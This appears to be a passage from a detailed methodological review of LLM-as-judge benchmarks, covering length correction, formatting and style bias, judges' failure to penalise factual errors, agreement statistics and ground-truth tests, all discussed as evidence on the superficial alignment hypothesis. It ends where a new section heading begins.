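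They then had GPT-3.5 criticise and rewrite the 1,000 responses, and trained again. These are the raw win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 for models built on Llama-2-7B:

| Training | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| All 52,000 Alpaca examples | 2.74% | 586 |
| *LIMA*'s 1,000 examples | 2.74% | 1,360 |
| 1,000 longest Alpaca examples | 3.16% | 1,810 |
| 1,000 longest, rewritten | 6.00% | 1,732 |
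| 1,000 longest, rewritten, with noise added in training | 7.88% | 1,801 |
| Meta's chat version (27,000 examples, 3 million preference pairs) | 4.96% | 1,479 |

On the face of it, 1,000 rewritten examples did better than Meta's whole post-training process, which would be strong support for *LIMA*'s corollary. Zhao and colleagues knew that length bias was the obvious objection, and they ran an unusually thorough set of checks:

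- On the five test sets used for the direct comparisons, the model's answers were about as long as those of the *LIMA*-trained model.
- Doubling the maximum answer length raised the best model's average from 1,801 to 2,478 characters, but its win rate slipped from 7.88% to 7.83%.
- They forced two rival models to keep writing for at least 150 tokens, so that the lengths matched, and their own model still won.
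- With Mistral-7B they matched lengths through the prompt, asking a rival for several paragraphs or asking their own model for as few words as possible. Their model won again, with both GPT-4 and Google's PaLM-2 as judges.
- After the early stage of training, answers grew shorter while the win rate kept rising.
- People preferred the model trained on the longest examples to the one trained on all of Alpaca in 71.0% of 425 judgements. The instructions told them to disregard length.

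They call this conclusive evidence that length bias doesn't explain their results. That seems right for the comparison with the full Alpaca dataset. Prompting for length is the most convincing check, because it compares answers that each model wrote naturally at about the same length. Forcing a model to continue after it has finished is less fair, since the extra text is likely to be padding. Raising the limit is weaker still, because only answers that had hit the old limit could grow. The average rose because a minority of very long answers became even longer.

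The case is weaker against the stronger opponents, the *LIMA*-trained model and Meta's chat model, because neither the length-matched tests nor the human ratings included them. On AlpacaEval itself, the answers from the model trained on the longest examples were a third longer than those from the *LIMA*-trained one. The models also beat GPT-4 Turbo only about 5% of the time, which makes it hard to tell which of them is better. With 805 instructions, a win rate near 5% has a sampling error of up to about 0.8 points, so the difference between 3.16% and 2.74% means little, and the difference between 6.00% and 4.96% isn't reliable either.

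The strongest evidence against length as the explanation is that rewriting the examples nearly doubled the win rate while the answers became slightly shorter. But the rewriting prompt for GPT-3.5 included an instruction to keep the content the same and suggestions to change the level of detail, add bullet points or use more comprehensive words. Even with length ruled out, the improvement could mean either that better-organised examples teach a model to give better answers or that GPT-4 Turbo rates that style of answer more highly.

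Multiple-choice benchmarks, which need no LLM judge, give some support to the first. The base model averaged 53.1%, the *LIMA*-trained model 55.9% and the model trained on rewritten examples 56.4%. Zhao and colleagues left out grade-school mathematics because none of their models could do it to any meaningful degree.

### When length carries content

Correcting for length is fair only if the extra length adds nothing of value. In the earlier paracetamol question, the advice to check the cold remedy's label makes an answer both longer and safer. If post-training taught a model to include such advice whenever it was needed, the regression could attribute some of the resulting wins to length and discount them. This overcorrection would move the fully post-trained model's score towards the lightly tuned model's and make the two look nearly tied.

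Hu and colleagues studied what judges reward in long answers. They divided an answer's quality into "desirability", which includes correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity, and "information mass", the amount of information in the answer, measured by its entropy. Repetitive text adds little entropy compared with varied text.

The first experiment held information roughly constant and varied desirability. Repeating GPT-4's answer three times tripled its length without adding information, and the judge preferred the single copy. Answers padded with broad, unrelated detail also lost heavily, so the judge wasn't rewarding length for its own sake. The second experiment asked GPT-4 for concise or detailed answers without changing anything else, and the win rate rose with the amount of information.

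In another test, they told GPT-4 to keep its answers within set ranges of length and compared them with its ordinary answers, which averaged 364 words:

| Average length in words | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

The raw rate more than triples between 146 and 708 words, then falls. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall to very long answers becoming less consistent. The result supports their account over a simple preference for length. But entropy doesn't distinguish useful information from useless or false information, so a judge that rewards information mass may still prefer an answer with three irrelevant facts over one that only answers the question.

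### Matching lengths instead

Hu and colleagues' alternative, AdapAlpaca, compares answers of similar length. They had GPT-4 write five reference answers to every AlpacaEval instruction, one in each range from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. The judge compares each answer from the tested model with the reference in the same range, so the win rate needs no adjustment afterwards.

They checked both methods against 25 people who work in the technology industry. The tested answers all came from GPT-4, under prompts asking for a concise answer, a detailed one, or one that was detailed, relevant and logical:

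| Prompt | Usual baseline: people | Usual baseline: judge, raw | Usual baseline: judge, corrected | Matched length: people | Matched length: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

For concise answers, the corrected rate is 24 points above the human rate, compared with 5 points for the raw rate. Hu and colleagues conclude that correcting for length afterwards is unreliable.

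The comparison is a little unfair because people judged the answers as written, whereas the corrected rate estimates the result at equal length. It is better to compare the corrected rate with how people voted when the lengths matched. By that standard, it is off by 6, 2 and 10 points, which is much less alarming. But for concise answers from Llama-3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B, it is still about 18 and 22 points too high.

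A likely reason is that very concise answers are nearly all shorter than the baseline's. The data then contain hardly any pairs of equal length, so the regression has to extrapolate the model's performance to a length it never wrote. The predicted score also includes credit for filling the extra space well, which the model may be unable to do. A lightly tuned model with very short answers could therefore nearly tie the baseline after correction without having shown that it knows what the longer answers contain.

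Length matching also has weaknesses. The ranges are wide, so a 40-word answer can be compared with a 190-word reference. This may be why GPT-4's concise answers lost most comparisons even against GPT-4's own references. An answer written to a word limit may also be worse than one written freely. In addition, GPT-4 was both the baseline and the judge.

Hu and colleagues also used their method to ask how much of the benefit of preference optimisation is length. They compared the Tülu 2 models before and after DPO, which made the answers about 40% longer:

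| Model size | Gain on AlpacaEval | Gain with matched lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.6% to 8.3% | 5.8% to 9.0% |
| 13B | 4.4% to 10.8% | 8.1% to 13.2% |
| 70B | 7.3% to 15.7% | 10.9% to 17.9% |

Matching answer lengths removed between a sixth and a third of the gain in percentage points. The reduction is larger in relative terms, since DPO more than doubled the smallest model's win rate on AlpacaEval but raised it by only about half at matched length. Length therefore inflated the measured benefit of preference optimisation, but a clear gain remained at all three model sizes, and that gain could still reflect substance or style.

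### What a corrected score can still hide

The length correction does not adjust for format or tone. Two 200-word answers get the same correction even if one has headings, bullet points and a cheerful opening, and the other is plain text. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding terms to the regression, such as whether an answer contains a list, but this works only for features that someone has thought of and can measure. Tatsu Lab's *AlpacaEval Leaderboard* also warns that judges such as GPT-4 may favour models fine-tuned on the judge's own output. Small training sets often come from such output.

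An output unrelated to the question has scored above 80% even after length correction, as Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?* records.

The main evidence that the correction improves AlpacaEval is that it brings the model rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and the Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 when Dubois and colleagues corrected for length. The improvement is somewhat uncertain, with a p-value of 0.07.

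A correlation of 0.98 with users' votes measures agreement with their preferences, not correctness. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that Arena voters may give more weight to surface features than to qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy. If voters and the judge both favor confident, well-formatted answers, that shared preference will raise the correlation.

A high rank correlation is also easier to achieve than telling apart two nearly tied models. A benchmark can put 38 models in almost the right order by separating the strong from the weak, even if it can't separate models ranked next to each other. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) reports that on 20 leading models, the corrected AlpacaEval had a correlation of only 0.91 with the Arena, compared with 0.94 for LMSYS's own competing benchmark, Arena-Hard.

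Judges can rank models in the same order and still give them very different win rates. Dubois and colleagues had three judges compare the same five models, and all three produced the same ranking. But Mistral Large's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 32.7% with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, 28.2% with Claude 3 Opus, and 45.5% with Mistral Large itself.

### AlpacaEval in 2026

AlpacaEval is now mainly useful for interpreting older results. According to Klu, the official leaderboard last changed on 27 December 2024 and has no leading models from 2025 or 2026. Klu recommends Arena-Hard-Auto and the human votes on Arena, which it considers better maintained. Arena-Hard-Auto also relies on an LLM judge, so anyone using it still needs to check for the effects of length and style.

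Repeating an old AlpacaEval test exactly has also become impractical. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed the preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, which was both judge and baseline, for shutdown on 23 October 2026, and a user in the forum thread *Deprecation notice* reported that it had already gone in March. The baseline's saved answers remain usable, but comparing them with new answers requires a different judge. AlpacaEval's maintainers added GPT-4.1 as an option in August 2025, but OpenAI plans to retire that model on 14 January 2027. EvalScope's *alpaca_eval* page describes a version of the test that still has the GPT-4 Turbo preview as its default judge and reports only the raw win rate.

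Scores from different judges aren't comparable, and a newer judge may have a different length bias from GPT-4 Turbo's. A tester comparing a new lightly tuned model with a fully post-trained model's old published score should therefore get the second model's answers and have one judge assess both sets. The length coefficients must also come from that judge's verdicts. If the two models' answers differ greatly in length, having both models write answers of similar length and comparing those directly is safer than relying on the regression.

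## Checking what the judge rewards

Besides length, an LLM judge may reward bullet points, a polite tone or an air of thoroughness, and it may miss false statements. A tester can audit the judge by changing answers in known ways and seeing whether the verdicts change.

A judge can score two unequal models as equal for two reasons. It may reward the weaker model's style enough to offset its worse content, or it may miss the difference in content. Style bias can only hide the difference if the models write differently. Lin and colleagues prompted a base model to write like a commercial chatbot, so its answers probably looked much like its opponent's, and a style that both models share can't favour either. In a comparison like that, the bigger worry is that the judge misses errors. Style bias can also exaggerate a gap between models, which would count unfairly against the hypothesis.

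### Five criteria and one verdict

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, audited judges on Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of 500 questions on which a judge compares each model's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4. They changed the judge's instructions so that it gave a preference on five separate criteria as well as an overall one. They then measured how closely each criterion tracked the overall score from model to model, averaging over three judges from OpenAI and one from Anthropic:

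| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

The instructions didn't tell the judges how to weigh the criteria, and Feuer and colleagues conclude that the judges gave style the most weight by default. They think this explains how a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, which gave verbose, didactic and blandly polite answers to everything, could rank above GPT-4. The subject of the questions also seemed to matter little, since the ranking of the models hardly changed when the researchers replaced the benchmark's carefully filtered questions with ones from non-technical Reddit forums such as AskHistorians.

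The correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because the same judge supplied the verdict and all five scores. A favorable overall verdict may have raised the style score, which psychologists call a halo effect. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) cites evidence that LLM judges often conflate criteria such as fluency and relevance. Models that do well on one criterion also tend to do well on others, which would help explain why correctness correlates with the overall score too.

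That overlap can't be the whole explanation. If the judges had weighted style and correctness equally, and the two had a correlation of 0.88, style's correlation with the total would have been about 0.97. A figure of 0.999 suggests that either style dominated the verdict or the judges gave their overall verdict as the "style" score. The low figure for safety means less, because most of the models had nearly identical safety scores, so safety could have done little to separate them.

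### Answers with a known flaw

Altering the answers gets around the halo effect, because the tester knows exactly what changed. Feuer and colleagues took the answers of their top-scoring fine-tuned model, made one kind of change at a time to all of them, and ran the judge again. To add factual errors, the researchers changed one important fact in each answer by hand, for example by saying that a condition never held when the original said it always did. GPT-4o mini made the other kinds of changes, with instructions not to alter or remove any factual claim.

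| Change to every answer | Loss of score |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Obnoxious, irritating tone | 96% |

The losses are relative to the model's original score, so a model with a win rate of 40% would fall to about 35% with an important error in every answer, to 15% with compressed answers, and to under 2% with sarcastic ones. If post-training had removed one important error from every answer, the model's win rate under this judge would have risen by only about five points.

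The changes differed in severity, though, because the sarcasm affected whole answers and the factual error affected only one statement. People also dislike being insulted, and Feuer and colleagues didn't ask human raters to score the altered answers, so we can't tell how far the judge's weighting of these flaws differed from people's. The results come from one benchmark and one judge, GPT-4o mini, which was chosen to save money.

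That judge is also weak. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested it on JudgeBench, where one of two answers is objectively correct, and it chose the correct answer 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It may therefore have failed to penalise some errors because it didn't recognise them. The reason hardly matters when interpreting a near-tie, because an unpenalised error has the same effect on the score either way.

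Wu and Aji had earlier asked both human raters and LLM judges to compare deliberately flawed answers. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) summarises their finding that answers with factual errors sometimes got better ratings than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Replacing the LLM judge with people therefore doesn't guarantee that factual errors will count for more, especially if the raters don't check the facts.

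### The same content in two formats

Zhang and colleagues also tested formatting on its own. They collected answers with a given formatting feature, removed the feature, and asked GPT-4 Turbo, the model behind AlpacaEval 2.0, to choose between the two versions. With ties counted as half a win, it preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the one with emojis 87%, and the one with a list 76%. They also found cases where bold text led GPT-4 to prefer an answer with worse content.

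Newer judges differ a lot from one another. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write two answers with the same content to each of 50 questions, one in plain prose and one in markdown, with headings, lists and bold text. Five judges compared each pair in both orders. In the table, +1 means that a judge always chose markdown, −1 means it always chose prose, and 0 means it had no preference. The last column covers 30 pairs that people also judged.

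| Judge | All topics | Mathematics | Creative writing | Chose markdown on the 30 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +1.00 | +0.25 | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.95 | +0.40 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | 73% |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.35 | −0.45 | 53% |

Without ties, a score of +0.76 would mean that markdown won 88% of the time. Two models with the same knowledge could therefore have win rates of 88% and 12% because of formatting alone.

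The two human annotators chose markdown 57% of the time. They agreed on only 53% of the pairs, hardly more than chance, so neither format was clearly better to read. But this was a tiny study, and one of the annotators was Soumik. The margin of error is about 13 points, so the true human figure could be as high as 70%. Even then, Claude and the Gemini models would have chosen markdown clearly more often than people do, but Llama hardly more often.

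### Is readable formatting part of a good answer?

One defense of the judges is that they should reward headings and lists because these help readers. The results by topic give this view some support. Most of the judges rewarded markdown much more for mathematics than for creative writing, and a derivation laid out in steps is easier to follow than a short story broken into bullet points.

Human users seem to share some of the judges' tastes. Zhang and colleagues found that in almost 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes, the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. Lists appeared in 39% of winners and 32% of losers, and bold text in 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers. The gap for bold text was much larger when GPT-4 judged answers on AlpacaEval, where 43% of winners and 17% of losers used it. Better models may simply use more formatting, so the votes don't prove that people like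 it for its own sake. Soumik's comparison avoids that problem by keeping the content the same, but it has only two annotators.

Chatbot Arena tries to separate formatting from quality with an option called style control. The site converts votes into ratings with a regression, and style control adds terms for length, headings, lists and bold text, which extends the idea behind AlpacaEval's length correction. It has the same weakness as that correction, because it also removes credit for formatting that helps readers.

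Whether to remove that credit depends on the question. A company that wants to know which chatbot its customers will prefer should keep the credit for formatting. But a researcher testing the superficial alignment hypothesis should remove it, even where formatting helps readers, because both sides agree that post-training changes style and disagree about what else it changes.

### Two findings about length

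Recent audits appear to disagree about whether judges still favour long answers. Soumik paired short answers, averaging 64 words, with expanded versions that averaged 178 words but were meant to add no new facts. On the same scale from −1 to +1, Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44 in favour of the longer version, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24, GPT-4o −0.04 and Claude Sonnet 4 −0.12. With only 50 pairs, the last two scores are too close to zero to show a preference for shorter answers. (The paper still has a sentence from an earlier analysis that attributes a preference for conciseness to all the judges, which these figures contradict.)

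Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges on ordinary answers from MT-Bench. For each judge, they correlated the difference in length between two answers with the verdict, and every correlation was below 0.011. They suggest that people who validate judges no longer need to prioritize length bias, though they limit this suggestion to the one set of instructions they tested.

Both studies included Llama 3.3 70B and the two Gemini models. These judges clearly preferred padded answers in Soumik's test, but their correlations in the other study were 0.003 or less. The studies' methods must account for much of the difference in results.

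Soumik's pairs isolate length by comparing an answer with what is mostly a padded copy of it. But answers from real models rarely differ only in padding, and a single model wrote all the padding. The MT-Bench answers are more realistic, but they differ in both length and content. If the longer answer is more thorough in one pair and rambling in the next, a judge's preferences can cancel out. A correlation also measures only a straight-line relationship, and a few pairs with very large differences in length can dominate it.

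Values so close to zero call for caution. With about 2,400 pairs, chance alone would often produce a correlation of 0.01 or 0.02, even if length had no effect on the judge's verdicts. Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders, so the length difference has to change sign when the answers swap places. If it doesn't, the two orders cancel and the correlation comes out near zero regardless of how length affects the verdicts.

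Human votes on MT-Bench also correlate with surface features, and may depend on them. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a predictor that used only surface features such as length, punctuation and formatting. It matched 67.4% of the human votes, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges agree with most of those votes, so their verdicts might correlate with length too. A tester checking a particular judge for length bias should use padded answers rather than assume that the problem has gone away.

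### What 85% agreement means

The usual argument for trusting a judge is that it agrees with people. But two raters who choose at random will sometimes agree, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Norman and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with 84.8% of the human votes on MT-Bench, but its kappa was only 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The other judges had similar gaps between percent agreement and kappa.

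They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that explains only part of it. A judge on MT-Bench can choose the first answer, the second or a tie, so chance agreement is about a third. The kappa formula then gives (0.848 − 0.333) / 0.667, or about 0.77. Most of the remaining drop to 0.49 probably comes from ties, which the 84.8% excludes and the kappa apparently includes. A kappa of 0.49 would correspond to agreement on about 66% of all pairs. Soumik counted ties and found that GPT-4o agreed with people on 65% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.44, which fits this explanation.

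Ties matter when the question is whether two models are equal. In Soumik's sample, people called 97 of the 400 pairs ties, while GPT-4o called only 14. A 50% win rate from such a judge means that the two models won about equally often, not that the judge rated their answers equally good. It may have picked winners more or less arbitrarily where people saw no difference.

The human votes aren't a perfect standard either. Chehbouni and colleagues describe a long history of vague instructions and inconsistent definitions in human evaluation. Among papers that validated LLM judges against the same set of human ratings, they found one that redefined "fluency", one that didn't define it and one that added irrelevant material to the original definition. A judge's high agreement with people is good evidence only if we know what those people were rating.

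### Can a judge recognise a correct answer?

JudgeBench is a better test for this purpose because its labels depend on correctness and not on preference. Norman and colleagues used 350 pairs of answers, including mathematics and coding problems. These are the results for 7 of their 21 judges:

| Judge | Kappa with human votes on MT-Bench | Correct on JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 96.4% |
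| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 95.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.48 | 92.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 66.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 81.2% |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 66.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.40 | 67.6% |

The best judges rarely chose the wrong answer. Norman and colleagues ran the tests in March and April 2026 with the models' extra reasoning switched off or limited, so today's best judges may do better. The criticism that LLM judges can't tell right answers from wrong ones is therefore out of date for the strongest models. It still applies to many older results, because even GPT-4o, which was released after both *LIMA* and Lin and colleagues' study, got a third of the pairs wrong.

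Agreement with human votes barely distinguishes these judges. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench. A tester who chose it for its agreement with people would have had a judge only moderately better than guessing on hard questions of fact and reasoning.

Noticing a small change of meaning can also be harder than picking the correct solution to a problem. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* tested whether judges notice such changes, using edited sentences from scientific claims. Some edits changed only the format, tone or word order. Others made the claim go further than the evidence, for example by extending a result from one river basin to all basins, or by removing a "may". Three people checked which edits changed the claim. Seven judges, most of them small or cheap models, kept their verdict on 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the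 edits that should have mattered.

The judges were worst at noticing a removed hedge, which changed their verdict 21% of the time. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, the most sensitive of the seven, missed 44% of changes in meaning. The researchers set each judge's threshold so that it ignored at least 90% of the harmless edits. A lower threshold would have caught more changes in meaning but raised more false alarms. The test used single sentences rather than whole chatbot answers, and it didn't include the strongest judges.

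The result is still a reason to be cautious about tests of the hypothesis. If post-training mainly taught a model to add warnings like the one in the sound paracetamol answer, a judge that overlooks hedges would give it about the same score as a model that never learned to add them.

### Auditing a judge step by step

An audit should use the same judge, instructions and settings as the real comparison, because different instructions can change which answers the judge favours. When Soumik asked GPT-4o to reason step by step, its score for favouring padded answers rose from −0.04 to +0.26.

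1. Swap the order of the answers. Run every pair both ways and report how often the verdict flips. Repeating the test in one order isn't enough. Norman and colleagues found that Qwen 3 8B gave almost the same verdicts each time, yet one position won about 69% of its comparisons. Many testers count a flipped verdict as a tie, but this pulls win rates towards 50%. In the extreme case, a judge that always picks the first answer would declare every pair of models exactly equal. Soumik saw a milder version on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better. Counting flips as ties lowered GPT-4o's accuracy there from 73% to 62%, because it turned correct verdicts into ties. If the flip rate is high, a near-tie may say more about the judge than about the models.

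2. Match the format. Have a model rewrite both sets of answers in the same plain style, check by hand that a sample of them still make the same claims, and run the judge again. If the gap between the two models grows or shrinks, formatting was probably affecting it. Asking the judge to reason first isn't a substitute. In Soumik's tests, it lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference for markdown only from +0.76 to +0.60.

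3. Insert errors. Take answers known to be correct, add one serious error to each without changing the style, and have the judge compare the two versions. Include some harmless edits as well, since a judge that reacts to every change would otherwise look perceptive. The errors should resemble what post-training might have fixed, such as wrong facts, faulty steps in reasoning and missing warnings.

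4. Use several judges, preferably from different developers, and report each one's result separately. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, gave ten recent models 600 answers to very hard questions, along with the correct answers, and asked whether each answer was right. The judges were 96.5% accurate on average. But when they were wrong, some mostly accepted bad answers and others mostly rejected good ones, and switching models changed that balance by up to 56 points. The accuracy may be slightly too high, because for most questions the researchers took the judges' own near-unanimous verdict as the truth.

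The third step also lets a tester estimate how much of a real difference the judge would hide. Suppose two models write equally good answers, except that one of them makes a serious error on a share *e* of the prompts. If the judge prefers the correct version in a share *s* of the test pairs, the better model's expected win rate is:

win rate = 50% + *e* × (*s* − 50%)

Suppose two models give equally good answers, except that one makes a serious error on 20% of prompts. A perfect judge would give the better model a 60% win rate. A judge that prefers the correct answer to the one with the error only 60% of the time would give it 52%, which on a benchmark the size of AlpacaEval is close enough to 50% to be explained by chance.

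Using more judges doesn't remove a bias that they share. Four of Soumik's five judges preferred markdown more often than the two annotators did, so a majority vote among them would have kept the preference. People with enough time and expertise to verify the facts therefore still need to check a sample of the pairs.

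## Testing knowledge and capability against known answers

A ground-truth benchmark scores answers against a key or with an automatic check, so a judge's preferences can't affect the result. It covers fewer kinds of questions than a judge can, because most everyday questions have no single right answer. But it can help test whether two models that a judge rates nearly equal have the same knowledge and skills. If they do, they should also score about the same on questions with known answers. Several teams have scored the same models both ways, and the results often disagreed.

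### Imitating ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA base models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, most of which came from ShareGPT, a website where users post their conversations. The largest training set had about 150 million tokens, so the models trained on it were given far more than the thousand examples allowed for a lightly tuned model. But all the models had only supervised fine-tuning, without preference optimisation or reinforcement learning.

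About 70 crowd workers blindly compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. They rated roughly 70% of the imitation answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. When GPT-4 was the judge, the trends were the same, but it favored ChatGPT slightly more.

The benchmarks told a different story. Training on this broad set of ChatGPT answers brought no improvement on MMLU, on the coding test HumanEval or on Natural Questions, which asks for facts found in Wikipedia. On Natural Questions the scores fell:

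| LLaMA model | Before fine-tuning | After broad ChatGPT answers | After targeted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31. The last column is for models trained on about 6,000 short factual questions that ChatGPT had written and answered in the style of the benchmark.

The broad training did teach ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the LLaMA base model also wrote one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the most heavily trained imitation model and 83% for ChatGPT itself when it answered a second time. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged to have an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%.

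One pair of answers shows how this could fool a reader. ChatGPT and the imitation model were asked how actor-critic methods improve on REINFORCE, which are two ways of training a system by reward. REINFORCE adjusts the system's choices directly from the rewards that follow. Actor-critic methods add a "critic", which estimates how good a situation is and so makes the learning signal less noisy. ChatGPT explained this mostly correctly. The imitation model's answer had the same layout, with an overview, a list of differences and a closing summary, but it stated that REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when standard REINFORCE has no critic. A crowd worker who had never studied the subject would have had little reason to prefer ChatGPT's answer.

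So human judges share this fault. Gudibande and colleagues removed coding questions from the human comparison because crowd workers couldn't review them reliably, but the workers still missed serious errors in answers to the remaining questions.

The study supports one part of the superficial alignment hypothesis. Fine-tuning taught the models a style without giving them ChatGPT's knowledge, and Gudibande and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of a model's capabilities. Larger base models improved the benchmark scores, while more imitation data didn't. The study undercuts the claim of parity, because people could rate a model as nearly equal to ChatGPT even when it knew much less. It can't show how much ChatGPT's own post-training contributed, since ChatGPT also had a different base model.

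The drop on Natural Questions may overstate the loss of knowledge. The benchmark counts only exact matches with the expected answer, so a model that has learned to reply in friendly full sentences could lose points on questions it can still answer correctly. The targeted questions had answers only a few words long, so training on them taught the expected format along with any facts. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the drops to a conflict between conversational training data and the benchmarks.

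### A judge that preferred wrong answers

Raghavendra and colleagues made a cleaner comparison because their two models had the same base, Llama 3 8B, and the same number of training examples. They trained one on *LIMA*'s 1,000 general examples and the other on 1,000 examples of the task being tested. They scored both for accuracy, then asked GPT-4o to pick the better answer, using *LIMA*'s instructions for the judge.

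| Test | Accuracy: *LIMA* examples | Accuracy: task examples | Judge preferred *LIMA* model | Judge preferred task model | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, mathematics | 14.7% | 46.5% | 84.4% | 0.24% | 14.2% |
| SubQA, multi-step questions | 21% | 36% | 20% | 57% | 23% |

On the mathematics problems, the judge overwhelmingly preferred the *LIMA* model, which was right a third as often as the task model. The task model's accuracy was 31.8 percentage points higher, so it must have been right and the *LIMA* model wrong on at least 31.8% of the problems. Even if every tie, task-model win and missing verdict fell among those problems, the judge would still have preferred a wrong answer to a right one on about 16% of the whole test.

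A likely cause is the format. The task model had learned to write terse chains of sub-questions and calculations that ended in a bare number, while the *LIMA* model wrote like a chatbot. But on SubQA, the judge preferred the more accurate model, and the gap between 57% and 20% is too large to dismiss even with only 100 questions. A judge can therefore be badly wrong on one kind of question and broadly right on another, and a tester can find out which only by scoring some questions both with the judge and against known answers.

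Training on a thousand mathematics examples raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy to 46.5%, which suggests that the model already had much of the ability. A defender of the hypothesis can cite the small number of examples as support. But *LIMA*'s examples, which taught the model to sound like an assistant, brought out far less of that ability, so a critic can reply that a model may adopt an assistant's style and still solve only one problem in seven.

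### Nineteen benchmarks and one judge

Feuer and colleagues, who found that an LLM judge penalised sarcasm more than factual errors, also built SOS-Bench, which uses ground truth instead of LLM judges. It combines 19 existing tests of world knowledge, instruction following and safety, with more than 152,000 items in all. They used it to compare publicly available versions of Llama 3 8B that had been post-trained in different ways.

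Among models with supervised fine-tuning, those trained on larger datasets tended to score higher in all three areas, especially instruction following. Scores on Arena-Hard-Auto, the LLM-judged benchmark, did not follow this trend. Feuer and colleagues contrast the trend with *LIMA*'s case for small, carefully chosen datasets. Their evidence is broad but not tightly controlled, because the datasets differed in subject and source as well as size. Size alone wasn't enough, since a model trained on 400,000 mathematics examples averaged 3.3% on the mathematics tests, compared with 13.8% for Meta's general-purpose Llama 3 Instruct.

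They also took three fine-tuned models and added DPO, using the same preference data each time:

| Fine-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu | 25.5 to 24.5 | 43.8 to 44.5 | 50.6 to 51.0 | 4.3 to 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 to 21.8 | 36.6 to 38.5 | 43.9 to 48.9 | 18.0 to 40.8 |
| UltraChat | 23.2 to 21.4 | 41.4 to 39.4 | 47.9 to 48.5 | 9.2 to 13.8 |

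With Magpie, DPO more than doubled the judge's score, while world knowledge fell by 1.8 points and safety rose by 5. World knowledge fell in all three models. The changes in instruction following are within the margin of error of about 3.5 points on each score. Even before DPO, the judge's ranking was nearly the reverse of the rankings in the other columns. The Tülu model had the lowest judge score but the highest score in every other column.

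The tests detected no increase in knowledge from DPO, so more knowledge can't explain the 22.8-point gain in the judge's score for the Magpie model. Some of that gain may come from clearer answers or fuller treatment of open questions, which SOS-Bench doesn't measure. The test results fit the hypothesis's claim about knowledge, but the five-point rise in safety fits less well with the claim that only style changes.

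Feuer and colleagues go too far when they define honesty by world knowledge, counting one model as more honest than another if and only if it does significantly better on knowledge tests. They reason that a model can't tell the truth if it doesn't know it. But a model can honestly admit that it doesn't know an answer, and it can mislead its user about things it does know. If a model learned to admit ignorance, it would lose the points it had earned from lucky guesses, so its measured honesty would fall even as it became more honest. The drop from 23.6 to 21.8 is evidence about what the model can recall or state, and a claim about honesty needs a different test.

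### How many examples are enough?

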